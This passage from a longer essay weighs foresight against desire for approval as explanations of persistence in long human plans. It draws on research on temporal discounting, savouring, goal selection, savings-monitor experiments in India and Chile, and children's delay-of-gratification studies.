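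The best test gave the suits different lengths. A person with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more of each, but she is halfway through the cats and three-quarters of the way through the cars. When Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted the forward-looking model to people's choices, it predicted a stronger preference for the short suit than people showed. The momentum model fitted better, though it did not reproduce people's slight dislike of the middle-length suit in some blocks.

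In simulations where the odds drifted gradually, relying on momentum did almost as well as looking ahead and took much less calculation. It did worse than looking ahead when the odds suddenly reversed, as they did in the experiment. Medical careers mostly resemble the gradual case, since students who do well in their second year usually do well in their third.

The sessions lasted about half an hour, and each experiment had between 39 and 67 anonymous participants. The experimenters set the odds, but participants built up their own progress, so the link between progress and later choices is partly correlational. Someone who liked cats might both have more cats and keep choosing them, although the model partly allows for this. The experiments didn't measure approval. Participants had no obvious audience, and imagined approval could explain the results only if it depended on the fraction of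 a suit completed.

The prediction error in the momentum equation contains a change in value but no reward, so a model can fit people's persistence without treating progress as a payment or reward. At the start of a goal, m is zero, which leaves only b. Momentum therefore can't explain why the student signed up for her first chemistry class, though it could help explain why she stays in medical school after four difficult years.

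### Choosing goals that will go better than expected

An account of that first step needs some way for people to pick a goal. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that they choose goals by how much better than expected the pursuit is likely to go. The attraction of a goal is the discounted sum of future prediction errors. As with the shaping bonuses, almost everything in the sum cancels, and what remains is

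U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it.

Suppose the student is choosing a piano piece to practise, and playing it well is worth 1. She has mastered one piece, so V and V̂ are both 0.9 and U is zero. A concerto is beyond her and she knows it, so U is zero again. With a third piece she expects 0.4 but could manage 0.6, so U is 0.2. She picks the third piece and loses interest once she can play it. An agent like this keeps finding new goals without anyone supplying them.

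If the student could foresee that the piece would go better than she expects, she ought to raise her expectations, and the attraction would vanish. Gershman avoids this problem by assuming that her estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while she works out her future prediction errors. People may think this way, but he offers no new experiment to show that they do.

He does cite findings that fit this idea. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on whether recent results had been better than expected. People also tend to prefer tasks they are improving at. In one study, children told to fetch stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play walked along a spiral drawn on the floor.

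A desire for approval could explain some of this. An adult had invited the children to play. One of Gershman's examples of an arbitrary goal is a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs, and someone who applies to the *Guinness Book of World Records* may well have an audience in mind.

A bigger problem for long plans is that surprise runs out. Gershman allows for this by mixing value and surprise in the formula V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is the weight on value. Take α = 0.2 and a student who correctly values medicine at 65.6. Its attraction is 65.6 − 0.8 × 65.6, or about 13. A new hobby worth 20 that she expects to be worth only 5 has an attraction of 16, so she would drop medicine for the hobby. The theory seems to explain why people start things better than why they finish them, unless they stop comparing goals once they have chosen one. Gershman's agent does alternate between choosing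 goals and pursuing them, and he accepts that it may then stick with a bad one.

### Enjoyment and its limits

Animals provide the clearest evidence that an activity can be rewarding without approval. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles for no external reward. They also describe rats, which are unlikely to imagine anyone's approval, crossing electrified grids to explore somewhere new. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore than eat.

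The evidence suggests that the animals don't explore just because they have learned that it leads to food. A signal that predicts food stops being rewarding if food no longer follows it, but the chance to explore remains rewarding. Children also begin exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploring and playing evolved to be rewarding because they helped animals reproduce, much as a taste for novelty helped Sorg's bird catch more worms.

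A student who loves solving chemistry problems could therefore be getting an innate reward every evening. But enjoying a puzzle for hours doesn't show that someone would enjoy fifteen years of training, and enjoyment tends to fade with repetition. Gershman cites evidence that people find a food less pleasant after eating it repeatedly. Harder problems may keep chemistry enjoyable for a while, but much of medical training consists of repeating tasks until they are routine.

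When the work stops being fun, the student may rely more on what it is for. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* (Höchli, Brügger and Messner, 2018) argues that people persist best when they combine concrete goals, such as revising on Thursday, with a broad aim tied to who they want to be. An aim like being a good doctor is never complete, so the student can't lose interest by finishing it, as she did with the piano piece.

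In one experiment that Höchli and colleagues review, people who thought about why vitamins mattered to them took more over the next two weeks than people who didn't. In another, fundraisers who read stories about how their work helped others raised more money for up to a month. Other evidence is only correlational, such as a survey in which people who found their work meaningful were also more engaged in it.

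The two experiments suggest that having a reason can keep people doing dull work, which foresight explains at least as well as an immediate reward does. They don't rule out approval as a motive. The fundraisers may have cared about the people they helped, felt guilty about slacking or pictured someone being grateful to them, and we can't tell which from the amount of money they raised. Byrnes would count the gratitude and perhaps the guilt as approval, but a wish for other people to do well is closer to what he calls Sympathy Reward.

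### Looking forward to it

Distant benefits can also give pleasure before they arrive. Loewenstein called this savouring, and it can make people prefer to wait. Suppose that a concert is worth 100 on the night and that the student discounts by 5% a day. She also enjoys looking forward to it, and k days beforehand this brings her 20 × 0.7ᵏ. With these invented numbers, the concert is worth the following to her today:

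| Days until the concert | The concert itself | Looking forward to it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 14 | 109 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 28.8 | 114.5 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 31.9 | 91.8 |

She would rather go in three days than tonight, even though she discounts the concert itself at a steady rate. Suppose the event were instead a dental operation worth −100, and she dreaded it as much as she looks forward to the concert. She would rather have it today than in three days, but she would put it off for ten days if she could. An experimenter who offered her only the three-day delay might conclude that she was unusually patient about concerts and not at all patient about dental operations.

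Gershman reports that people usually prefer outcomes that improve over time, even when a rising series of payments adds up to less than the alternative. Savouring would explain this, because a rising series leaves the best until last and lets people look forward to it. Gershman's own theory would also explain it, because improvement keeps producing pleasant surprises. People may want a rising salary partly because it shows that an employer values them, but that is unlikely to explain why they also prefer discomfort that eases over time to discomfort that gets worse.

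Pigeons do something similar. In a 1974 experiment by Kendall, they could choose food every time, or food half the time with a coloured light that signalled in advance whether food was coming. They chose the second option and got half as much food. When the lights didn't predict food, they strongly preferred the reliable option. They seem to have valued the good news in itself, though Gershman explains the result by prediction errors.

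Savouring can add a lot to the value of a fifteen-year plan. Suppose a student is working towards a career worth 100, with a discount factor of 0.95 per year, and looking forward to it gives her a pleasure of 5 × 0.9ᵏ each year, where k is the number of years left. At the start, the career itself is worth 46 to her, and the anticipation adds another 23. But she gets only about 1 unit of that pleasure in the first year, compared with 4.5 in the last. Anticipation is therefore weakest when she enrols, unless she can imagine the distant career almost as vividly as a near one.

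Savouring is also a weak reward for individual steps, because she can daydream about being a doctor on the way to a party. Skipping one lecture will take away that pleasure only if it makes her doubt that she will ever qualify. What she pictures also matters to the dispute with Byrnes. If she pictures her aunt's face at the graduation ceremony, savouring is partly about approval after all, but she might just as easily picture a patient walking out of the hospital.

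## How far ahead human valuation reaches

Byrnes could accept that people plan by foresight and still doubt that an 18-year-old values a career fifteen years away enough to take a chemistry class for it. If people discount steeply, the career is worth almost nothing to her now, and something nearer, such as approval or enjoyment, has to motivate her instead. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the career would keep 46% of its value. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how steeply people discount, and their estimates of that percentage differ by a factor of millions.

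### Choices between sums of money

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) reports hypothetical choices made by 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the later sum rose to $600 and then $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Elsewhere the sums were in local currency, starting at about a tenth of average monthly household income.

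Someone who turns down the $750 gives a reward a year away less than 67% of the weight of an immediate one. If she discounts by the same proportion every year, she gives a reward fifteen years away less than 0.3% of that weight. Someone who waits for $505 gives a reward a year away at least 99% of the weight of an immediate one and, with the same constant discounting, gives a reward fifteen years away at least 86%.

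Ruggeri and colleagues scored each person's answers from 0, for always making the patient choice, to 19, for never making it. The average score was 10.3, and country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation was among people in the same country.

People may refuse the later sum because of inflation rather than impatience. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $750 will then buy only what $500 buys today. Scores rose with inflation, but in countries with severe hyperinflation people discounted extremely steeply only when they were receiving money. If they had only been allowing for rising prices, they would have been just as keen to postpone payments. Perhaps some doubted that the promised money would arrive.

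Patience also depends on the size of the reward. About 14% of participants took the smaller, earlier sum when the stakes were low but waited when the sums were ten times larger. A career is worth far more than a month's income, so questions about $500 may make some people look less patient about careers than they are.

### Seconds and days

Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, used real money and much shorter delays. They had 63 students in Shanghai choose between four coins immediately and a later amount, which was larger in most trials. In one task the delays ran from 3 to 64 seconds, and students who chose to wait watched a clock until the coins arrived. In another the delays ran from 3 to 64 days, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision, after the delay if the student had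 chosen to wait.

Students who were impatient about seconds tended to be impatient about days, with a correlation of 0.61. But by the median estimates, a reward lost half its value in 34 seconds in the seconds task and in 28 days in the days task. Even after allowing for the different sums at stake, the students discounted more than 10,000 times as steeply when the delays were in seconds.

The participants might have looked at the number and ignored the unit. To check this, Lukinova and colleagues gave another 16 people delays in days and in weeks, and they treated seven days much like one week. Watching a clock may also be unpleasant in a way that waiting for a bank transfer is not. Lukinova and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because the unpleasantness would have to roughly cancel, by coincidence, the 86,400-fold difference between a second and a day.

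They think it more likely that people judge a delay by comparing it with others they have recently considered. In the first few trials of the seconds task, students were more willing to wait than they were later, as if a few seconds still seemed short compared with the days they had just been thinking about. If people judge delays this way, 64 days seems long partly because nothing else on the list is longer. A student choosing among careers that all take years to enter may find fifteen years less daunting than we would predict from her answers about coins.

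The link between the two kinds of waiting may not hold in general either. *Experience Matters* reports that people's choices in tasks where they lived through the delays did not correlate with their discount rates from a standard questionnaire.

### Saving and borrowing

Household finances provide evidence over longer periods. Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2007), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, studied American households headed by someone who had finished high school but not college. About 68% of them were paying interest on credit card debt in any given month. Yet the median household in its fifties had built up wealth worth about two years' income, not counting Social Security and similar pensions. Often the same people borrowed at a real interest rate of 12%, which looks impatient, and locked money away for a return of 5%, which looks patient.

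The economists simulated households from age 20 to 90, with uncertain incomes, children, credit limits and an asset that the owner could not sell. They then looked for the discount rates that best reproduced the real pattern. The best single rate was 16.7% a year, but no single rate could produce both the debt and the retirement wealth. Using two rates, 39.5% for the first year and 4.3% for each year after that, fit much better. In the version published in 2026, Laibson, Lee and colleagues estimate that people give anything that isn't immediate half as much weight, and then discount it by only 1% for each year of delay.

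The following table converts these results into the weight that a reward keeps after one year and after fifteen:

| Source of the estimate | After 1 year | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Saving and borrowing, 2026 version | 50% | 43% |
| Saving and borrowing, 2007 version, two rates | 67% | 37% |
| Saving and borrowing, 2007 version, one rate | 85% | 8% |
| Turning down $750 in a year for $500 now | under 67% | under 0.3% |
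| Coins delayed by days | 7% | 0.5% |
| Coins delayed by seconds | 0.0001% | 0.000007% |

The fourth row assumes a constant yearly rate. The last two extend the hyperbola that fits the median estimates far beyond 64 days, the longest delay the students considered. The household estimates deserve more trust here because they come from decisions that had consequences decades later, and the best-fitting versions leave the career with considerable weight.

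These estimates still depend heavily on the model. When the 2007 paper also estimated how much people dislike risk, instead of assuming it, the short-run rate fell from 39.5% to 15%. Estimates also differ between groups. The paper cites a study of welfare recipients by Fang and Silverman, who found a short-run rate of 108% and a long-run rate of 13%. At those rates, a reward fifteen years away would keep about 5% of its weight.

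Byrnes could also object that the model omits the pride he thinks people take in saving. Proud savers will save more than the financial return justifies, and the extra saving would be counted as patience in the model. So the low long-run discount rate might partly reflect the approval that Byrnes thinks motivates people to save.

### Signing up and turning up

If the 2026 estimates are roughly right, steep discounting is a bigger obstacle to studying than to enrolling. Suppose an evening of study means 1 unit of lost enjoyment for the student and brings a career benefit of 1.5 units fifteen years later. On the night, the lost enjoyment counts in full and the career benefit is worth only 0.65 to her, so she goes out. When she decides whether to enrol a year in advance, the lost enjoyment is also in the future. She counts it as 0.50 and the career benefit as 0.64, so she enrols.

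When she enrols, the sharp initial drop in value applies equally to everything the plan involves, so she weighs near-future costs against distant benefits, both discounted at 1% a year. On this account, approval might help her through the Fridays, but she doesn't need it to enrol.

### What the rates predict

It isn't obvious that a person's discount rate for money is related to how she chooses a career. Story and colleagues found that it predicts some of how people look after their health, which also pays off slowly. According to one meta-analysis they cite, smokers discount money more steeply than non-smokers by a little over half a standard deviation. In a study by Chapman and Coups, 45% of people who didn't discount a future parking fine accepted a free flu vaccination, compared with 29% of those who did.

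But how people discounted a flu-like illness was unrelated to whether they had the vaccination. Only four studies in the review compared discounting of health with behaviour, and most of the relationships they found were weak or absent. In the clearest exception, current and former drug users discounted health more steeply than other people. If discount rates showed how much people care about the future, we would expect the rate for health to predict healthy behaviour better.

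The rate at which people discount money may partly reflect how badly they need cash. A South African survey found that both very ill and very healthy people discounted money more steeply than people in average health, and the researchers suggested that the very ill needed it for treatment. The goal people have in mind can matter too. Migó and Treadway (2026), in *What's the Goal?*, cite experiments in which framing a task's goal differently changed the discount factors estimated from people's choices.

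### Foresight that gets blurrier with distance

People could also make impatient choices without minding the wait. Laibson and the economist Xavier Gabaix argued in 2017 that this will happen if people have to imagine future rewards and imagine distant ones less accurately. A sensible person relies less on an inaccurate estimate, so distant rewards influence her choices less.

A simple version of the argument uses standard statistics. Suppose that the prospects a student might consider have an average worth of zero and a variance of s², and that the error in her picture of a prospect has a variance that grows by n² for each year of delay. Her best estimate of a prospect t years away is then

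estimate = picture × s²/(s² + n²t) = picture/(1 + kt), where k = n²/s²

This gives the hyperbolic curve again, although she has no preference for earlier rewards. If k = 0.2 per year and she pictures being a doctor as worth 100, she will treat it as worth 25 when it is fifteen years away. If she learns enough about the job to reduce k to 0.05, she will treat it as worth 57. Her patience about other things needn't change, which would help to explain why people's discount rates for money and health are so weakly related.

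The estimate shrinks towards the value of the average prospect, which need not be zero. Suppose the average career is worth 60 and the student pictures one distant career as worth only 20. With k = 0.2, she should treat it as worth 50, because her unflattering picture is probably wrong. So imprecise foresight should make people overvalue unattractive careers that are far off, whereas ordinary discounting would make those careers matter less. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two apart.

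*The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* (Johnson and Grabenhorst, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between 24 cookies and a fashionable bag of the same monetary value, both for future delivery. Some first thought about the short-term harms of eating the cookies, such as nausea, and others about long-term harms, such as diabetes and heart disease. The long-term harms were much worse, but the people who thought about nausea were less likely to choose the cookies than those who thought about disease. This result fits either explanation. Participants may have discounted the diseases because they were distant, or they may have known exactly what nausea feels like and had only a vague idea of diabetes.

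### Do better planners wait longer?

If patience depends on foresight, we might expect people who plan more to discount less. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017), in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*, tested this with 168 people who chose between money now and money later and did a task that separates planning from habit.

In the second task, participants chose one of two images. Each image usually led to its own pair of images but occasionally led to the other pair. Participants then chose from the pair they reached, which might bring a payoff. If the left image unusually leads to the right image's pair and the participant wins, someone acting out of habit will choose the left image again because a win followed it, while someone who plans will switch to the right image because it leads to the winning pair more often.

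Most people did some of each. Solway and colleagues analysed the results in 24 ways and never found a relationship between planning and discounting. Other evidence they review is contradictory. People with addictions tend to plan less and discount more, as the theory predicts, but L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, has increased both planning and discounting.

The result counts against the idea that patience about money depends on a general tendency to plan. It is weaker evidence about careers, because remembering for a few seconds which image leads where may have little to do with imagining life at 33. Planning well could also make someone less patient, because a person who foresees a bleak or uncertain future has good reason to take the money now.

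Several experiments have found that people discount less when experimenters ask them to think about the future. In one, Peters and Büchel reminded participants of personal events due to happen around the time a reward would arrive, and the participants became more willing to wait for it. The effect was larger in people whose brain activity showed stronger signs of vivid imagination.

Solway and colleagues suggest that people may normally choose between sums of money without imagining the future much, and that imagining it makes the later sum more appealing. If so, laboratory choices could underestimate how much a distant career matters to someone who has been daydreaming about it for months. The student has had far more prompting to picture herself as a doctor than a participant gets to picture spending $15 next month. But these experiments don't rule out approval as part of the explanation.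 Many of the events people look forward to involve friends and family, so picturing one might make waiting attractive partly because of the company.

### Getting the most reward for one's time

Another explanation of hyperbolic curves starts from the fact that an animal waiting a minute for one piece of food can't spend that minute looking for another. In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) worked out how an agent would choose to maximize its reward per unit of time.

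Suppose that an animal can get a reward r by waiting for a time t, and that it then spends a time T on other things, earning reward at a rate ρ, before the next opportunity comes. To find what the delayed reward is worth to it now, we can look for the immediate reward, v, that would give the same overall rate:

(v + ρT)/T = (r + ρT)/(t + T)

Solving this gives

v = (r − ρt)/(1 + t/T)

The numerator subtracts what the animal could have earned elsewhere while it waited. The denominator discounts the reward hyperbolically with k = 1/T, so the steepness of the curve depends on the animal's surroundings as well as its character. For example, if the animal earns nothing between opportunities and they come 20 seconds apart, a reward of 10 after five seconds is worth 8, and the animal should prefer it to an immediate 4. If they come two seconds apart, the same reward is worth only 2.9, and the animal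 should take the 4.

This could account for part of the gap that Lukinova and colleagues found. A student who watches a clock for a minute can't use that minute for anything else, but she can get on with her life while she waits two months for a transfer.

Real animals come close to this ideal when deciding whether to accept or refuse a single offer, but when choosing between two rewards they take the smaller, sooner one too often. Sutlief and colleagues think that animals give too little weight to the time they spend between opportunities. In the example with a 20-second gap, an animal that acted as if the gap were three seconds would value the delayed reward at 3.75 and wrongly take the 4. Their paper develops this theory but doesn't test it with a new experiment.

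The theory also assumes that the agent will eventually face the same choice again, which an 18-year-old choosing a career will not. But if she has a fixed number of working years, getting the most reward per year means getting the largest total, so she has no reason to discount. Suppose an ordinary job would give her a reward of 5 a year for 45 years, while medicine would give her −2 a year for 15 years and then 10 a year for 30. The job averages 5 a year and medicine 6, so she should choose medicine. An agent that also maximizes reward per unit of time could look very impatient when choosing between rewards a few seconds apart.

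### Saving in the monkey brain

Single-neuron recordings offer some evidence that a future reward can influence brain activity before the reward arrives. Johnson and Grabenhorst review experiments in which monkeys decided, one step at a time, whether to take a reward or keep saving for a later one. The researchers recorded from the amygdala, a brain region better known for its role in emotion.

Some neurons there signalled the value of the reward the monkey was saving for, taking into account the delay and effort involved. Others signalled how many steps it planned to save for, what it would choose at the current step, or how far it had got. Many of these signals appeared only when the monkey had chosen the plan itself, not when the experimenters imposed it. They also wavered when the monkey made mistakes.

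The value signals are the most relevant to Byrnes's challenge, because they might be what inclines the student towards the chemistry class today. But unlike the student, the monkeys were saving over a series of steps in a laboratory, for a reward they had practised earning. The recordings also don't show that a monkey would stop saving if these neurons stopped firing.

### Following people for years

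None of these studies measured people's discounting and then followed them as they attempted a fifteen-year plan. Researchers could come closer by linking experiments with official records, as *Preferences of adolescents* does for young people who chose between 1,000 Hungarian forints now and a larger sum in two weeks. Solway and colleagues note that discount rates for money are fairly stable over a year, so a measurement at 18 could stay informative for some time.

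Two weeks is too short a delay to measure this, though. The smallest later sum was 1,030 forints. If the discount rate is constant, a person who is only just willing to wait for that sum values a reward a year away at 46% of its immediate value, and one fifteen years away at about 0.001%. Someone who values a reward a year away at 99% would also choose to wait. The task can therefore identify very impatient adolescents, but not which of the others would find a distant career worth working for.

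In a better study, researchers would ask applicants about the career itself, such as how much they would give up to qualify at 30 instead of 33. They would estimate each applicant's short-run and long-run discount rates separately, ask whose opinion of the plan the applicant cares about, and record who was still training five and ten years later. If discounting stops people, those with high long-run rates should rarely enrol, and those with high short-run rates should enrol but drop out. If Byrnes is right, knowing who would be impressed by the plan should predict enrolment and dropout far better than either rate does.

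Even that would leave doubts about cause and effect, because a student who is short of money may both take the $500 and give up on medical school. Researchers could reduce these doubts with an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the applicants watch detailed, realistic films of a doctor's working day. They would watch alone, so that they learned about the job without meeting anyone they might want to impress. If an unclear picture of the future had been holding people back, those who liked what they saw should become more patient about medicine but no more patient about money, and more of them should still be training years later.

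## What approval does to persistence in experiments

If steep discounting makes studying harder than enrolling, approval may matter most in the middle of a long plan. Experimenters can test this by letting someone else see whether a person keeps going. They have found that an audience often helps, but it is less clear whether approval is the reason. They have followed people for months or a couple of years, not for fifteen years.

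### A neighbour who sees the passbook

Byrnes's example was someone saving for a car. *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment* (Breza and Chandrasekhar, 2019) reports a similar test with about 1,300 people in 60 villages in Karnataka, India. Each person drew up a six-month savings plan and chose a bank or post office account for it. Some then got a *monitor*, another villager who learned every two weeks how much they had saved in that account.

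People made their plans before they knew whether they would have a monitor. Surveyors visited every saver once a fortnight to check the passbook and remind them of their goal. Since savers with and without monitors got these reminders, reminders alone can't explain the monitor's effect.

In 30 of the villages, monitors were randomly assigned to savers. After six months, people there with a monitor had saved 36% more than people without one, counting all their accounts and any cash at home. The comparison included 549 people, with a 90% confidence interval of about 5% to 76%. The extra savings seem to have come from working more and cutting unnecessary spending.

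Even so, only about 14% of people with a monitor reached their savings goal, compared with 7% of those without one. Saving a third more is useful even if you miss your target, but a medical student who does a third more work and still fails her exams won't become a doctor.

Breza and Chandrasekhar already had data on who visited, lent to and prayed with whom in each village, so they could test whether the monitor's social position mattered. People saved about 17% more when their monitor was one standard deviation more *central*, meaning linked to more people, directly or through others. They saved about 20% more when the monitor was a friend of a friend than when the monitor was one step further away.

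This fits Byrnes's view that we care more about someone's approval when more seems to be at stake in dealing with them. But it also fits an explanation based on foresight. In Breza and Chandrasekhar's model, a saver benefits later from dealing with people who have heard that she is responsible, and a central monitor can tell more of those people. More than 60% of monitors talked about their saver. Fifteen months after the experiment, other villagers' opinions of a saver's reliability were more likely to match her results if her monitor had been central.

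A villager who took no pleasure in being admired could therefore still have had a good reason to save. Byrnes doubts that people usually think that far ahead when they try to impress someone. But many villagers told Breza and Chandrasekhar that they wanted to impress their monitor, and some gave specific examples of how it could help them in future. At least some had thought about the benefits, though perhaps only when a researcher asked.

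Paying the monitors could also have contributed to the effect. Monitors earned 50 rupees, about a dollar, if their saver reached half her goal, and another 150 if she reached all of it, so they had a reason to nag. If nagging explained the effect, savers with monitors should have clustered just above the halfway mark, but among people close to that mark, those with monitors were less likely to be above it. This test used few people, and Breza and Chandrasekhar accept that only an experiment without payments would settle the question.

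Fifteen months after the reports to monitors stopped, the gap in savings was about as large as before, although it could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). If the gap was real, people didn't need fortnightly approval to keep what they had saved. But leaving money in an account is easier than continuing to add to it, and some long plans, such as finishing a degree, require new work every year.

In the other 30 villages, savers chose their own monitors. They saved about as much as people with randomly assigned monitors, but so did people in the same villages who had no monitor. Breza and Chandrasekhar found signs that villagers there had more unplanned conversations about saving, which people without monitors may have overheard. Those conversations could have spread reminders or advice as easily as a wish to be admired.

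### A buddy who made no difference

Kast, Meier and Pomeranz (2018), in *Saving more in groups*, found that people in Chile also saved more when others could see whether they did, but a second experiment suggested that being watched might not be the reason. The participants were 2,687 clients of a microcredit organisation, mostly owners of very small businesses, who already met regularly in groups. Some groups were offered a basic savings account. In others, members were offered the same account and could also announce a weekly savings goal, have the group check their deposit slips, and collect stickers towards a diploma.

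Over 12 months, people in the second set of groups made 3.7 times as many deposits, and their average balance was almost twice as large. A third set of groups got an account paying 5% real interest instead of 0.3%, but made hardly any more deposits than people with the basic account. However, the average balance in a basic account was only about $9, on which the higher rate would have earned about 42 cents more in a year, so this result doesn't show that approval motivates people more than money does.

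The average also obscures how few people saved regularly. More than half of those who opened an account in the groups with public goals never made another deposit, and only 5% made at least ten in the year. The number of deposits fell sharply over time, but in the last three months these groups still made more than three times as many as the basic groups.

A year later, Kast and colleagues tried to find out which part of the programme had worked. They asked 871 account holders to set a weekly goal for the next three months. People in one group could choose a "Savings Buddy", who received the same weekly text message as they did about whether they had made their deposit. People in a second group could receive the message privately, along with the share of similar people who had made a deposit that week. The control group got no messages.

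People in the control group made an average of 0.14 deposits over the three months. Offering messages with a buddy added 0.24 deposits and offering private messages added 0.30, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. If admiration for each deposit had been keeping people going, messages with a buddy should have added more deposits than private messages did.

The buddies don't seem to have been too lenient, since 31% of participants chose theirs for being strict and only 5% for being relaxed. The figures about other savers probably weren't as motivating as a buddy, since participants learned that, on average, only 6% of similar people had made a deposit that week. Kast and colleagues suspect that regular feedback made the difference, but they had no group that received plain reminders.

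The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect of approval. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the buddy could have added up to about 0.15 deposits, as many as the control group made in total. Only about four in ten of the people offered either service signed up, which would have diluted any difference. Even the private group knew that somebody was checking their account.

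The choice of buddy may explain why an observer seemed to matter in India but not in Chile. A third of participants chose a son or daughter, and a quarter chose their partner. A daughter already has a settled opinion of her mother and is unlikely to tell the neighbours about a missed deposit, so her watching gives little incentive to someone who saves to build a useful reputation. It is less clear why it wouldn't motivate someone who saves because approval feels good, though her approval may not depend on the deposits.

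The effect of the messages disappeared when the messages stopped. We would expect this if each deposit had to be rewarded with approval, but also if people only needed reminders.

Saving may not have been in these people's interest, because they were borrowing at an annual rate of 90% and could have used the money to borrow less. Kast and colleagues think a small reserve for emergencies might still have been worthwhile, but they don't claim that the programme made anyone better off. Approval could similarly keep a student in medical school after she has good reason to leave.

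### What messages do without an audience

Experiments that add an observer often add messages too, so we need to know the effect of messages alone. Kast and colleagues cite a study in Peru, Bolivia and the Philippines in which monthly reminders increased savings by 6%. Saavedra (2016) reports in *Nudging Youth to Develop Savings Habits* that a year of monthly reminders raised the balances of young account holders in Colombia by 28%, not far below the effect of a monitor in India.

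Messages can also backfire. Andrieş and Walker (2022), in *When the message hurts*, found no evidence that text messages increased saving in Romania, whether they were general reminders or told people about their peers' savings goals. Both kinds reduced saving among people who had set their own goal, especially if the goal was high. Andrieş and Walker suggest that the messages drew attention to unrealistic goals. Without messages, people who set goals saved more than people who didn't.

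The effect of a message therefore seems to depend on whether the goal still looks achievable. A weekly report might encourage a student who is passing chemistry but lead one who is failing to give up. If an admired professor also read those reports, the failing student could still care about his approval even if she started working less.

### Children who think someone will find out

Fengling Ma and colleagues found a larger effect over a much shorter time. *Delay of Gratification as Reputation Management* (2020) reports two experiments with 273 three- and four-year-olds in China. Each child could have a small reward (a sticker or a cookie) immediately or twice as much after 15 minutes. According to The Psychologist's *A new take on the marshmallow test* (2020), fewer than 25% waited the full time under normal conditions. The share rose to 40% when the experimenter said that a classmate would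 find out how long they had waited, and to almost 70% when the experimenter said that their teacher would.

Kiderra notes in an account for the University of California that nobody had told the children waiting was good, so they seem to have worked out for themselves what would impress a teacher. Fear of getting into trouble might explain part of the teacher's effect, but it is less likely to explain the classmate's, since a classmate has little power to punish.

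Some children may instead have been more confident of getting the second cookie when they thought their teacher would hear about the experiment. *Delaying gratification depends on social trust* (Michaelson et al., 2013) found that people were less willing to wait for hypothetical rewards from characters who seemed untrustworthy.

A later set of experiments, *If They Won’t Know, I Won’t Wait* (2023), made trust less important by putting the reward in a box that a timer would open. The 210 children were between three and five. Some believed that they could leave the room without the researcher knowing, while others had to ring a bell to tell her that they wanted to leave. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children Motivated to Earn Social Approval Over Treats, Study Suggests* gives the shares who waited 15 minutes:

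| Reward for waiting | Would the researcher know? | Stickers | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more | No | 10% | 10% |
| Three more | No | 33% | 13% |
| One more | Yes | 40% | 43% |

The researcher's knowledge had a much larger effect than tripling the reward with cookies, but the two effects were too close to rank with stickers. If the conditions were equal in size, each had about 30 children, so the gap between 33% and 40% amounts to two children.

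Ringing the bell may have been unpleasant in itself. In a third experiment, the researchers removed the bell and told the children that she would be waiting outside the door. Half of them waited the full time. But these children still had to face her if they gave up early, so they may have been avoiding her disappointment more than hoping for her admiration.

Whether people enjoy approval or dread disappointing others could matter a lot over fifteen years. A student who enjoys her professor's approval has a reason to go to his lectures, while one who dreads his disappointment can avoid it by staying away. The children in the experiments could not avoid the researcher, but an adult who abandons a plan can often avoid the people who expected her to finish it.

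Other people can also make waiting worthwhile without approving of it. Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025), in *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, gave 66 British five- and six-year-olds a cooperative task, each paired over a video call with another child who was secretly working with the experimenters. The participants waited longer if their partner promised not to eat his treat than if he said he might. His promise made waiting more likely to be rewarded, even for children who didn't care what he thought of them. The participants may also have wanted not to let him down.

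Fifteen years is more than half a million times as long as a 15-minute wait. Gail Heyman, a psychologist who worked on both Chinese studies, suggests that waiting times predict later success partly because they measure how much children care about what others value. But the link is weaker than psychologists once thought. Watts and colleagues (2018) found that the correlation between how long children waited and their achievement in adolescence was half as large as in the original studies. It shrank by a further two-thirds when they controlled for family background, early ability and home environment.

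Most of the variation in achievement came from whether a child could wait at least 20 seconds. Whatever made the Chinese children wait through the last ten minutes may therefore be a poor predictor of which of them could finish medical school.

### Approval that comes too early

Approval could also weaken a plan, depending on when people give it. The saver in the earlier example gets 3 units of approval for each of her twelve weekly deposits. If her friends instead gave her all 36 units when she announced the plan, the total would be the same, but she would give up 2 units of enjoyment with each deposit and get no approval in return.

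If she wanted only approval, she would announce the plan and then stop. She will continue only if she wants the car enough, or if her friends would think less of her for giving up. Approval for an intention may therefore replace the work, whereas approval for each completed step should encourage it. For example, a family might help a student become a doctor more by asking how her chemistry course is going than by celebrating her decision.

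The savings experiments don't test this directly. The Chilean groups combined public announcements with weekly checks, and Kast and colleagues had no record of who made an announcement. More than half of those who opened accounts in these groups never made a second deposit, as we would expect if the announcement had satisfied them, but inertia could also explain this. The control group in the text message experiment also told an interviewer their weekly goals, and almost none of them later saved regularly.

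An audience may also disapprove of the plan itself. Breza and Chandrasekhar cite an experiment by Jakiela and Ozier in which some women made worse financial decisions when others could see them, apparently to avoid relatives' claims on the money. People with such worries may have stayed out of the Indian experiment. Only 57% of potential savers came to its opening meeting, and they knew beforehand that they might get a monitor. The 36% increase therefore applies to people who were willing to let a neighbour see their savings.

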